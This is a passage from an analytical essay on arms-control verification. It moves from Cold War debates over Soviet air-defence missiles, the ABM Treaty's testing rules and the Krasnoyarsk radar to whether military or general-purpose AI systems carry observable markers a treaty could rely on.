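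By the following November, the agencies disagreed. The main text of the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1965) described the system as "probably" a long-range air defence, although missile defence remained possible. The intelligence chiefs of the Army, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought missile defence more likely. The heads of naval intelligence and the National Security Agency leaned towards air defence but thought it was too early to be confident.

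The footnotes were longest in 1967. The DIA now thought that the system was mainly for aircraft, but it would not rule out some local defence against missiles. Army intelligence thought that sites with suitable radar support could intercept warheads. Major General Jack Thomas of the Air Force went much further, judging that the system could probably defend a wide area against missiles even without help from the large radars. He argued that the Americans had recorded many Soviet radar signals they could not identify, and that some of these might be guiding the missile. The Navy's intelligence chief, in a one-sentence footnote, called the system's ability against missiles negligible.

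Thomas's argument was hard to refute because it depended on what the Americans had failed to identify. According to Manteuffel, in the mid-1970s the United States still had no recording of the radar signals from a Tallinn-type missile engagement. American sensors could photograph an antenna quite well but rarely captured enough of its signal to show everything the radar could do.

A CIA officer who reviewed the 1967 footnotes suspected that the agencies' interests had affected their judgement. The Air Force had to get its missiles through Soviet defences, and stood to gain a new missile if those defences looked strong. The Army would run any American missile defence. The Soviet system faced the approach routes of land-based missiles and bombers, so it posed little threat to the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The explanation is plausible, though the CIA was itself a party to the dispute.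 It does not show that the Air Force was wrong to worry, because underestimating a missile defence would have been much worse for the Air Force than for the CIA.

In the 1968 estimate, available as the State Department's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968), the majority considered a present ABM ability "unlikely" but could not exclude it, and doubted that the Soviet Union would modify the missile to provide one. By then the Soviet Union was building the system, now called the SA-5, on a large scale, with about 60 complexes and perhaps 100 expected by 1973. The dissenters, the Army and the Air Force, now conceded that the missile was very probably meant for use against aircraft, air-launched missiles and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. They still found it odd that the Soviet Union would spend so much on air defence when missiles had become the greater threat. One explanation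 is that the programme had begun about a decade earlier, when the United States was planning a fast, high-flying bomber that it later cancelled.

The 1971 estimate had no dissenting footnotes on the subject. Later events seem to have supported the CIA's view. Libya fired SA-5s at American aircraft in 1986 and missed, and NATO gained control of some of the missiles when Germany reunified. Manteuffel concludes from the information that emerged that the SA-5 could not intercept ballistic missiles.

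### Did the doubt produce more warheads?

Manteuffel makes the larger claim that uncertainty about Tallinn sped up the American deployment of multiple-warhead missiles, or MIRVs. MIRVs were meant to exhaust the defence. If the Soviet Union had 100 interceptors around a city, at least 50 of 150 warheads would get through, however good the interceptors were. Putting several warheads on each missile was the cheapest way to outnumber the interceptors.

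By this account, many officers disliked MIRVs before 1964 because they expected MIRVs to replace missiles. Two hundred warheads are cheaper on 20 missiles than on 200, but an enemy can destroy 20 missiles more easily. The prospect of a large Soviet missile defence gave the officers a reason to keep all 200 missiles and multiply the warheads. The resulting Minuteman III programme cost around $12 billion, when the entire American defence budget was little more than $50 billion a year.

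The timing supports only part of this claim. The United States decided to deploy MIRVs in November 1964, when it had found only a few Tallinn-type sites, all unfinished and without missiles. It was also watching construction around Moscow, and the Soviets paraded the Galosh missile that same month. Soviet missile defence in general therefore explains the decision better than Tallinn does. The scholar whom Manteuffel quotes on the motive also refers to "missile defense installations" in general.

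Tallinn probably did more than the Moscow system to keep the MIRV programme going. The Moscow system eventually had only 64 launchers, few enough for the United States to overwhelm without MIRVs, whereas the Tallinn system spread to more than a hundred sites. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited Tallinn when he urged a Senate subcommittee to support MIRVs, and said he found it hard to accept that the system was only for air defence. By the time the Army and the Air Force softened their position in October 1968, the United States had already begun flight-testing the new missiles.

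### What Article VI prohibited

The ABM Treaty of May 1972 barred both countries from building a missile defence of their whole territory. According to NTI's *ABM Treaty*, each side could have two sites with no more than 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the number of sites to one. The parties would check compliance by national technical means, as they later would under SALT II.

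The treaty did not limit air-defence missiles, and the Soviet Union had many. At more than a hundred sites with 18 to 30 launchers each, the SA-5 alone would have had 1,800 to 3,000 launchers or more. If even a modest upgrade had turned them into missile defences, the limit of 100 interceptors would have done very little to restrict Soviet missile defence.

Article VI(a) addressed this upgrade problem. Each side promised not to make its other missiles, launchers or radars able to stop strategic ballistic missiles, or parts of them, in flight. Each also promised not to test such equipment "in an ABM mode".

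The first promise covers what worried the negotiators, but it is difficult to check. The Tallinn debate had shown that experts with the same photographs could disagree for years about what a missile could do. The second promise covers an activity that sensors have some chance of detecting. SALT II's type rule later relied on flight tests in a similar way, but Article VI was stricter because it prohibited the test altogether.

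### Defining a test "in an ABM mode"

The treaty did not define the phrase, so the United States issued its own definition when it signed. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) sets out the criteria. Washington would consider an interceptor tested in an ABM mode if its owner did any of the following:

- flew it against a target on the path of a strategic ballistic missile;
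- flew it in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range;
- flew it to an altitude that made no sense for the targets of air defence.

A radar would qualify if it measured a target re-entering the atmosphere on a strategic missile's path, or if it took measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range. The Americans exempted radars used for range safety or for recording test data.

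All of these criteria concern things that happen outdoors and over long distances. They do not require an observer to know what a missile's designers intended or how its guidance works.

American officials also used a rule of thumb known as the "Foster Box". John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told the Senate in 1972 that tests of non-ABM systems should stay below a target speed of 2 kilometres per second and an interception altitude of 40 kilometres. A ballistic missile with a range of only about 400 kilometres reaches roughly that speed, so the limit was well below the speed of strategic missiles. The United States treated a test outside the box as a reason for closer review rather than as a violation, which was sensible because a simple threshold will sometimes be wrong.

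In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed an SA-5 radar operating at Sary Shagan during ABM tests. The Soviets might have been using it to learn how to track warheads, but they might also have been watching for stray aircraft or recording the test. The Americans had exempted the last two uses, and detecting the radar's signal does not show why the operator switched it on. The Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, and the Soviet activity stopped shortly afterwards.

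In 1978 the two governments agreed on a definition of testing "in an ABM mode". They kept the text secret, but American officials described part of it. A radar met the definition if, for example, it tracked and guided an ABM interceptor, or if it tracked a strategic missile while working with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. Tracking a missile was not enough by itself. The definition was narrower than the American one of 1972, which had counted measurements of a re-entering target even without an interceptor.

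In return, the parties accepted some rules that would make tests easier to interpret. They would not test air-defence and ABM components at the same place and time, or use air-defence radars to take measurements of strategic missiles. In 1985 they reportedly also agreed not to launch strategic missiles towards a test range, or ABM interceptors from it, while air-defence components were operating there. The exceptions were for air safety and defence against hostile aircraft, and a party that used one had to report and explain it.

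These additional rules banned some harmless activity to remove the innocent explanation. Once neither side was supposed to run an air-defence radar during an ABM test, an observer who saw one running no longer had to guess why. SALT II's ban on turning cruise missiles into drones had a similar effect.

The 1978 definition did not end the argument. In February 1990, the administration of George H. W. Bush charged that Soviet use of air-defence radars during ABM tests had probably violated the treaty, while acknowledging that it knew of no violations of that definition. It based the charge on the United States' own 1972 definition, which the Soviet Union had never accepted.

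### Why an untested defence is hard to trust

A ban on testing works, to the extent that it does, because a government is unlikely to rely on an untested defence to protect its cities. The ban does not physically prevent anyone from firing an air-defence missile at a warhead.

Stopping a warhead is difficult because the timing must be precise. A warhead travelling at seven kilometres per second moves 70 metres in a hundredth of a second. The radar has to find it, distinguish it from debris or decoys, and predict its path, and the interceptor has to reach the right point at nearly the right moment. A small error at any stage can make the interceptor miss. Engineers usually discover such errors by firing at realistic targets, often many times. The Soviet SA-12 was an air-defence missile also intended to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It reportedly hit its ballistic target only once in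 20 attempts, and those targets were much slower than strategic ones.

Long-range missile tests are also hard to hide, whereas software tests would not be. As early as 1965, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could have fired no more than a few anti-missile interceptors to very high altitudes without American knowledge. It expected Moscow to carry out full tests against targets resembling intercontinental missiles, and thought it had a good chance of identifying those tests before the system was ready for use. So a cheater would have had to either test the system and probably be seen, or rely on one that might not work.

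The CIA applied this reasoning to the SA-5 in *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982). It did not believe that Moscow could secretly give the SA-5 or the newer SA-10 more than a marginal ability against strategic warheads. An open programme of modification and testing, however, could have made the two systems a useful supplement to a real missile defence, for instance by protecting small areas or stopping missiles launched from China or Europe.

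The DIA dissented again, more than a decade after the earlier footnotes had ended. It held that the Soviet Union had designed the SA-5 for both air and missile defence. It thought the system could use tracking data from other radars to defend a region against simple warheads without decoys. The Army had made a similar argument about radar support in 1967.

The testing rule reduces the owner's confidence in an upgraded system more than it reduces the rival's fear of one, because a defender wants to know that most of its interceptors will work, while an attacker may worry if there is a fair chance that some will. The rule also depends on the owner needing to test the complete system. But an interceptor with a nuclear warhead can miss by a larger distance and still succeed, and the Soviet Union could legally learn a good deal from testing its Moscow system. This may be why the definitions covered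 air-defence equipment operating alongside ABM equipment in such detail.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Large radars needed a different rule. Such a radar can warn of an attack, track satellites or guide interceptors, and a government can test and use it for permitted purposes without showing whether it could also direct a missile defence. Large radars also take years to build, so a state that already had suitable ones could build a nationwide defence much faster than one that did not.

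The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar there can detect approaching missiles, but it is exposed to attack and poorly placed to manage a battle over the interior. Radars for tracking objects in space could be built anywhere.

In mid-1983, American intelligence discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Moscow said that it was for tracking objects in space. Three features made this hard to believe:

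- **Location.** The site filled a major gap in the Soviet early-warning network. There was no convincing reason to put a space-tracking radar there.
- **Orientation.** The radar's faces were at an angle suited to targets coming over the horizon, which is typical of early-warning radars.
- **Design.** The radar resembled eight other Soviet radars, finished or under construction, that were clearly for early warning.

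A radar's coverage depends on its location and orientation, and nobody can move or turn a building that size quickly. Location and orientation were therefore good markers by the four-question test drawn from the bomber treaties, since they were visible from space, related to function and slow to change.

The features also counted against the most alarming interpretation, that Krasnoyarsk was meant to direct a missile defence. It reportedly would have operated at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern radars that guide interceptors. Low-frequency radars suit long-range warning, but they track less accurately and nuclear explosions can easily blind them. In 1987 the Soviet Union let in an American congressional group, which found ordinary windows, dependence on outside electricity and no protection against nuclear blast. Moscow most likely wanted to save money, since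 covering the same gap legally would have required one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia.

The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and the following month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty. Good markers had shown fairly quickly that the explanation was false, but the admission took six years of pressure and a change in Soviet policy.

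### When some ability is allowed

Unlike the Krasnoyarsk dispute, most disputes about air-defence missiles were about degree: how much ability the missiles had against ballistic missiles. The Bush administration conceded in its 1990 report that virtually any air-defence missile has some. It said the treaty forbade only a "meaningful" ability with military significance, not an incidental or insignificant one.

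This was a reasonable interpretation. Most modern air-defence missiles might, with luck, hit a slow warhead that fell close to the launcher, so a literal interpretation would have outlawed them. But the treaty gave no number for "meaningful", so each government had to judge how well the other's missiles would do in a kind of battle that had never been fought.

American agencies disagreed about how well the SA-12 could defend against strategic warheads. In the CIA's 1982 estimate, the majority judged that it could have a significant ability to defend a small area, on certain assumptions about its design. The intelligence chiefs of the Air Force and the Navy thought there was too little evidence for this and that the ability would be marginal on less generous assumptions. The Air Force argued for the smaller threat here, although it had been the most alarmed of the services about Tallinn. The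 US government never charged that the Soviet Union had tested the SA-12 in an ABM mode, but it said publicly that the missile might have some ABM capabilities.

### Demonstrated or inherent ability

In the 1990s, the two governments reversed positions. Iraq had fired dozens of short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War, and the American Patriot system had performed poorly against them. The United States wanted better *theatre missile defences*, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. The treaty did not limit these defences, but Article VI prohibited giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles.

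The ABM Treaty did not precisely define a strategic missile. According to the Congressional Research Service, the parties used a minimum range of 5,500 kilometres for land-based missiles in 1972. They also counted an old Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres, because a submarine can approach the coast. By the 1990s both sides had retired such missiles, while China had a land-based theatre missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres. A defence against the Chinese missile would have looked like an ABM system under the 1,400-kilometre standard.

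In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM interceptor only if it had *demonstrated* the ability to destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reached 7 or more. A theatre defence with some theoretical ability against strategic missiles would therefore remain permitted as long as nobody tested it against a target above the 5-kilometre threshold.

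Russia also wanted to count *inherent* ability, meaning what an interceptor could do whether or not anyone had tested it. It proposed a limit of 3 kilometres per second on the interceptor's speed and a lower threshold for the target's speed. It also wanted limits on radar power and on the number and location of the defences.

Each standard has a serious weakness. A demonstrated standard is easy to check because target tests are visible, but an interceptor's performance declines gradually past the threshold. As some critics pointed out, one that reliably hits targets at 5 kilometres per second may still hit some at 7. An inherent standard is closer to Article VI, which prohibits giving a system the ability as well as testing it. But if each government has to estimate what the other's interceptor could do, they will repeat the Tallinn debate.

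Limiting interceptor speed was a clever compromise in principle, because a sensor can measure speed during a test flight and a faster interceptor can protect a larger area from one launcher. But protecting a larger area is just as useful against theatre missiles. The US Army's Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), whose interceptor reached about 2.8 kilometres per second, would have met the Russian limit. The United States rejected the limit because it would have ruled out the Navy's two options for defending a wide area from ships, which had speeds between 4 and 4.8 kilometres per second.

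### The 1997 lines

The governments signed a settlement in September 1997, after four years of talks. They agreed never to test a theatre defence, whether its interceptor was fast or slow, against a target missile faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The Russian figure of 3 kilometres per second was kept only as the dividing line between the rules for slower and faster interceptors, though some critics in the United States mistook it for a speed limit.

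| System | Interceptor speed | Treatment under the 1997 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| THAAD | About 2.8 km/s | Permitted automatically if its test targets stayed within the limits |
| Navy Theater Wide | Just under 4.5 km/s | Same target limits, but no automatic clearance; each government judged its own system, using the 1978 definition |
| Any space-based theatre interceptor | Treated as above 3 km/s | Prohibited |

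The parties banned the space-based interceptors because they saw no workable way to distinguish them from ABM interceptors. A strategic missile is an easier target from orbit than a theatre missile because it spends longer outside the atmosphere. Any space-based weapon that could stop the permitted target, a theatre missile, could therefore also stop a strategic missile. The United States had no plans for such interceptors, so it gave up little at the time by agreeing to ban them all.

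On the central question, the agreements were closer to the American position, because they mainly regulated tests. Russia got other reassurances. The parties promised not to deploy theatre defences that would pose a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces. They also agreed to announce tests against ballistic targets in advance and to exchange technical data each year, including the length and diameter of interceptors and the highest speed they had shown. These cooperative measures would have made a sudden improvement easier to notice.

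Critics objected that "realistic threat" was a weaker standard than Article VI. To judge it, a government would compare the whole defence with the whole opposing missile force, whereas Article VI prohibited giving even one interceptor the ability to counter one strategic missile. Other critics feared that the United States would hold back its own designs to avoid arguments with Moscow. The two sides also disagreed about who would decide whether fast interceptors complied. Some Russian observers thought that both governments had to agree, but the Clinton administration insisted that Russia had no veto.

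President Clinton had promised to submit the agreements to the Senate once the Russian parliament approved START II, an arms reduction treaty. The parliament approved it in April 2000, but Clinton had still not submitted the agreements by the end of that month.

The testing rule continued to constrain American plans. In July 2001, according to NTI, a Pentagon review group found that some proposed tests could violate the treaty. One plan would have used ships' radars to track long-range targets, and another would have run ABM and non-ABM radars together, much as the Soviet Union had done at Sary Shagan in the 1970s. The deputy secretary of defense, Paul Wolfowitz, said that the United States would postpone or change the tests if it could not agree with Russia on changes to the treaty. In December, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw so that it could test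 and develop missile defences freely. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, which made the 1997 agreements clarifying it moot.

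## Does military purpose leave a visible mark on an AI system?

The ABM Treaty's negotiators could not observe what the other side intended to do with an air-defence missile, so they banned tests that sensors had some chance of detecting. A treaty that capped military AI but permitted civilian AI would face a similar difficulty, because "military" often describes how someone intends to use a system.

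### Purpose, use and capability

A system's *purpose* is what its developer or owner intends it for. Its *use* is what people do with it, and its *capability* is what it could do if somebody tried. If an army fine-tunes a crop-counting system on photographs of tanks, the system can count tanks as soon as the training ends, even if nobody uses it on a battlefield for years. If the army then lends it to a museum to catalogue old tanks, its use is civilian but its capability has not changed.

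Outsiders have to infer a system's purpose from what it can do or what its owner does with it, so a marker can show only capability or use. SALT II's strict standard concerned capability, since it required that a tanker be unable to bomb. The ABM Treaty's testing rule concerned use. Brezhnev's promise not to increase the Backfire's range concerned purpose, and the Americans could not check it.

Capability is sometimes good evidence of purpose, as it was for the Krasnoyarsk radar. But this inference works only when a design gives up performance at one job to do another better. If a program does both jobs equally well, its design is weak evidence of which one the owner intended.

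Some treaties refer to purpose anyway. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but sets no limit on a laser's power. States have mostly kept to it so far, and a rule about purpose may be enough when few states want to break it. However, Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, and many armed forces regard AI as extremely valuable.

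Another option is to define military AI by who owns it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines it as any system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. Outsiders may be able to find out who runs a system, but this definition also covers a chatbot that fills in soldiers' travel forms, and there would be little reason to cap that by treaty.

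### When states can tell military technology from civilian

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is pursuing a military or a civilian activity. It depends on how the military and civilian versions differ physically, how differently states develop and deploy them, and how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

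Inspections need to be more intrusive when a technology's military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and they reveal more when the technology is widely integrated. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check for armed drones might also learn how the company builds its power systems, or which buildings to bomb in a war. A technology with both problems is in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but can't accept them because they would reveal too much.

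They compared this prediction with the record for 24 arms technologies. Some of these changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from 1970: limits that each side could check from outside | Warships in the 1920s and 1930s: limits without inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

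Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet space programme was using the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles had moved into silos, and the United States had stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this change in the American position mainly to the divergence between the rockets. They cite a 1971 intelligence estimate that also attributed it to those differences, not to better satellites.

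Military and civilian spacecraft can be hard to tell apart, because one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. American officials insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Inspections might have settled the matter, but they would have exposed satellites that American forces and businesses depended on. Three rounds of talks had failed by 1989.

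Nuclear plants are just as ambiguous, because a plant that enriches fuel for a power station can also produce material for a bomb. But an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear companies, but they raised no wider security concerns.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because any sign of military use would be deep inside the software and the technology will probably spread through every army and economy. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession, but admit that a state would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

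The forecast is reasonable, but it has less support than the historical findings. AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They say that including such technologies would have seemed to strengthen their theory, since no treaties limit them, but that the lack of treaties is weak evidence because states had little to gain from limits. The dead zone also has only five cases, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, though a poorly verified one.

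More seriously, the forecast treats AI as one technology. In the historical cases, Vaynman and Volpe separate early drones, which they found easy to distinguish, from those made since 2006. A missile-guidance network and a chatbot that drafts memos differ at least as much as two generations of drone, so they are probably not equally hard to identify.

### Size, weight and behaviour

Markers are most promising when AI is part of a weapon, because a weapon needs physical parts, namely an engine, fuel and a warhead, to reach its target and do damage. Lamberth and Scharre propose that states limit physical traits that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload, while leaving each other free to install any software. This proposal generalizes the ban on small armed drones that CNAS had suggested.

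An observer can estimate the range of a missile-carrying drone as large as a light aircraft from its size. Its *hard points*, the fittings under the wings that hold the missiles, show that it can carry weapons. Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that inspectors could confirm the absence of hard points, bomb bays and guns. Hard points do well on the four-question test as a marker for armed drones. They are visible, the aircraft needs them to carry missiles, and adding them to a whole fleet would take time. The marker is much weaker for small drones, since a soldier can strap a grenade to a hobby model in minutes.

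But hard points do not show whether a person at a remote console or the computer on board chooses each target. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that changing from one to the other could be as simple as throwing a software switch. A drone that waits for human approval may already find, track and rank its targets by itself, in which case the change only removes the wait for approval. If a treaty permitted remotely controlled drones and capped autonomous ones, no visible feature of the aircraft would therefore distinguish the two.

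To make verification easier, Altmann would prefer to ban armed drones altogether, but about 40 countries already own them and are unlikely to give them up. He also doubts that armed forces would let inspectors read the control software, and the owner could install a different version after an inspection.

Lamberth and Scharre also suggest regulating what autonomous systems visibly do, regardless of how they are programmed. For instance, states could agree on how an uncrewed naval vessel should behave near other ships or signal that it is about to use force.

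Behaviour can also reveal that a weapon is autonomous. Altmann mentions two signs: a drone that reacts faster than a person could, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the state could plausibly have operators for. These are unusually good markers because they show that a human could not have been in control. A cheater could avoid them by slowing the machine down, but Altmann thinks faster reactions are probably the main military reason for wanting autonomy, so the cheater would lose much of the benefit.

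The state could fly its drones slowly in peacetime and save the faster mode for a war. As with the ABM Treaty, the question is whether it would trust a mode it had not tested. Gubrud and Altmann expected that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under full computer control, on a scale that would be difficult to conceal. This seems less reassuring than it was for missile defence, because developers can do some of the testing in simulation, and a test flight can look the same to a satellite whether a person or a computer is choosing the targets. An ABM test was far more conspicuous because it needed a target that behaved like a strategic missile.

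### Checking human control after an attack

Since they could not find a marker on the weapon, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack afterwards. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands given, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. A tamper-proof device called a "glass box", whose design is public, computes a *hash* of the record. This is a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed even one bit of the record. The box stores the hash with the time of the command.
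3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. The command must come before the shot.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes. Months later, it asks for the full records of some attacks, which it picks at random or because they look suspicious, and checks that they still match.

The state keeps its own records until they no longer matter to the fighting, and nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash. Altmann expects the added burden to be small because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

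A matching hash proves that nobody has altered a record since the glass box processed it, but the record could have been falsified before then. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove who gave a command. They would also require commanders to judge targets without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of someone's hands can't show how much thought went into a decision, so an operator who approved every target the computer suggested would still leave a record with no visible fault.

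A state could also use unregistered weapons, which would have no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* addresses this with routine inspections and national intelligence, which should notice any prohibited programme large enough to be a strategic threat. That may be true of a large fleet of unregistered drones, but it is less convincing for a hidden software mode on registered ones, because the scheme checks use and cannot reveal an ability that the owner has not yet used. Altmann says that ways of cheating still need systematic study.

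### Commercial models in military offices

Visible markers are much less likely when AI plans, analyses or writes code, because it produces only text or data. A plan to move an armoured division and a plan to deliver flood relief both involve trucks, fuel and a timetable, and the same assistant can draft both.

The American armed forces now use commercial general models on a large scale. In December 2025, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with a government version of Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok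 on 31 August.

The military versions appear to closely resemble the public ones. The Pentagon said that ChatGPT Mil offered "a familiar commercial experience" in a secure environment. All three products are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform* (2026) quotes the department's description of ChatGPT Mil's work as planning, policy, logistics and administration, much of which any large company also does. The announced differences are mostly in where the models run and which features they offer. They don't suggest that ChatGPT Mil has any military capability that the public version lacks.

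Other versions differ more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has supported the American armed forces since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. In 2025, it announced a custom set of models called Claude Gov. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited a person familiar with the models who said they could work in top-secret environments. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reported that the company had trained them for intelligence and defence work and modified them to "refuse less" when handling classified material. Yet Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says they went through the same safety testing as its other models.

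Training for defence work would change a model's weights, but an outsider can't see the weights. Fewer refusals may not show any new ability at all, since the public model might be able to do the same work and decline. (A developer can also release one model with two levels of safeguards, in which case even the weights are identical.)

Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI verification with nuclear verification. One treaty banned a Soviet missile that looked the same from the outside as a permitted one, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts who disagreed could repeat the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI, and they think methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet mature enough to convince every expert.

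An army would probably struggle to hide a service with 1.7 million users, but finding the service would show outsiders only that the army uses AI. A treaty would be more likely to limit particular uses, such as recommending targets, and those might involve a few dozen people on the same network as everyone else. Outsiders also know about these American models mainly because the Pentagon and the companies announced them. A more secretive government could run similar models without telling anyone.

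### Five possible markers

The table below applies the four questions from the bomber treaties to features that might separate military AI from civilian AI. The answers are judgements. "Reverse" means turning a permitted civilian system into a capped military one.

| Candidate marker | Visible? | Ability depends on it? | Slow and conspicuous to reverse? | Whole type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No | Partly | No; fine-tuning can add what is missing | Only exact copies |
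| Sensors and weapon interfaces | Partly | Yes for firing, no for choosing targets | On large vehicles, but not small ones | Usually |
| Communication links | Partly | Remote control needs one, autonomy doesn't | No | No |
| Hosting on classified networks | Rarely, unless announced | No | No; the owner can copy the model across | No |
| Terms of use | Only if published | No | No | No, each customer separately |

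Sensors and weapon interfaces score best, which fits the pattern so far, because they are part of the weapon and not the AI. But even here, an observer can see the fitting that holds a missile and not the software that determines when to release it.

An observer could reasonably conclude that a large armed drone with no antenna or other communication link was autonomous, because it could hardly be under remote control. But an antenna wouldn't show that a drone needs an operator, because the drone may be able to attack without using it. A treaty might require that permitted drones fire only while connected to an operator, but the software would have to enforce that.

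Hosting on a classified network is weak evidence about a model's user and even weaker evidence about the model itself. GenAI.mil, for example, serves an entire military workforce for unclassified work. A treaty that used classified hosting as its marker would count an intelligence agency's spelling checker as military but leave out a logistics planner on GenAI.mil.

The terms of use have already caused a serious dispute. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use AI products for any lawful purpose. Vincent recounts that the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. Both sides evidently thought the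 terms mattered, but a rival state is not a party to such a contract and may never see it. Two copies of the same model can also run under opposite terms.

### Crops and tanks

The crop counter and the tank counter are hard to tell apart by any of these markers. An army needs labelled photographs of tanks to train its version, but armies photograph tanks for many reasons, and the files would fit on a memory card. Both versions can use an ordinary camera. Thermal cameras would help find tanks at night, but farmers also use them to find dry patches in a field.

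A fast onboard processor does not reliably distinguish military systems from farming ones. A weapon may have only seconds to recognise a tank, so it needs such a processor. A farmer can wait until evening for a crop count, but a drone that sprays individual weeds has to recognise them in flight, so it needs the same kind of processor.

Whether the military purpose is visible depends on where the count goes. A missile that uses it has a range and a payload that a treaty can limit. But if the count goes into a report for a general, there may be nothing to see except a drone with a camera, even though the general might benefit from it just as much.

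A type rule like SALT II's would not solve the problem. If using one image model to count tanks made every model of the same design military under the treaty, the treaty would also cap the models used in crop counting, medical scanners and many phone cameras.

### Patching and attacking

Suppose a model searches software for *vulnerabilities*, flaws that let an outsider do something the owner did not intend. A company might use the model to repair its own products, and an intelligence agency might use it to break into a rival's computers.

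A company securing a program and an agency planning to attack it both begin by using an AI model to search for flaws. When the model finds one, both want an input that triggers it, to confirm that the flaw is real. The company then writes a repair and tests it with the same input. The agency turns the input into a reliable tool and looks for a way to deliver it unnoticed. The two jobs differ only after the flaw is confirmed, and a model that writes code well may be able to help with either.

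Training data doesn't distinguish an AI system built for cyberattacks from one built for defense, because attackers and defenders both study published flaws and repairs. An attack system also has no special sensors that would identify it. Network traffic is ambiguous, because security companies probe their clients' computers the same way attackers probe their targets. Hosting is ambiguous too, because a government may use the same model to attack other networks and protect its own.

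The best available marker is probably the owner's conduct, in particular whether it reports the software flaws it finds to the software's maker. Outsiders can count the reported flaws but not the ones the owner withholds. A state that reported ninety flaws and kept ten for attacks would still appear to contribute generously to everyone's security.

The owner may not have meant to build such a tool. Lamberth and Scharre point out that large general models have abilities relevant to cyberattacks by default, because they are good at many things.

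## Does generality leave a visible mark on an AI system?

A treaty could limit general AI systems instead of military ones. Its parties would not have to determine an owner's intent, because a chat assistant is general even if its owner only uses it to draft contracts.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives some reasons to treat narrow systems more leniently. Narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and may be easier to understand, and a machine probably needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own in the world. These are decent reasons, but they don't make every narrow system safe, since a model that only designed poisons would be very narrow and still dangerous.

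### Three meanings of "general"

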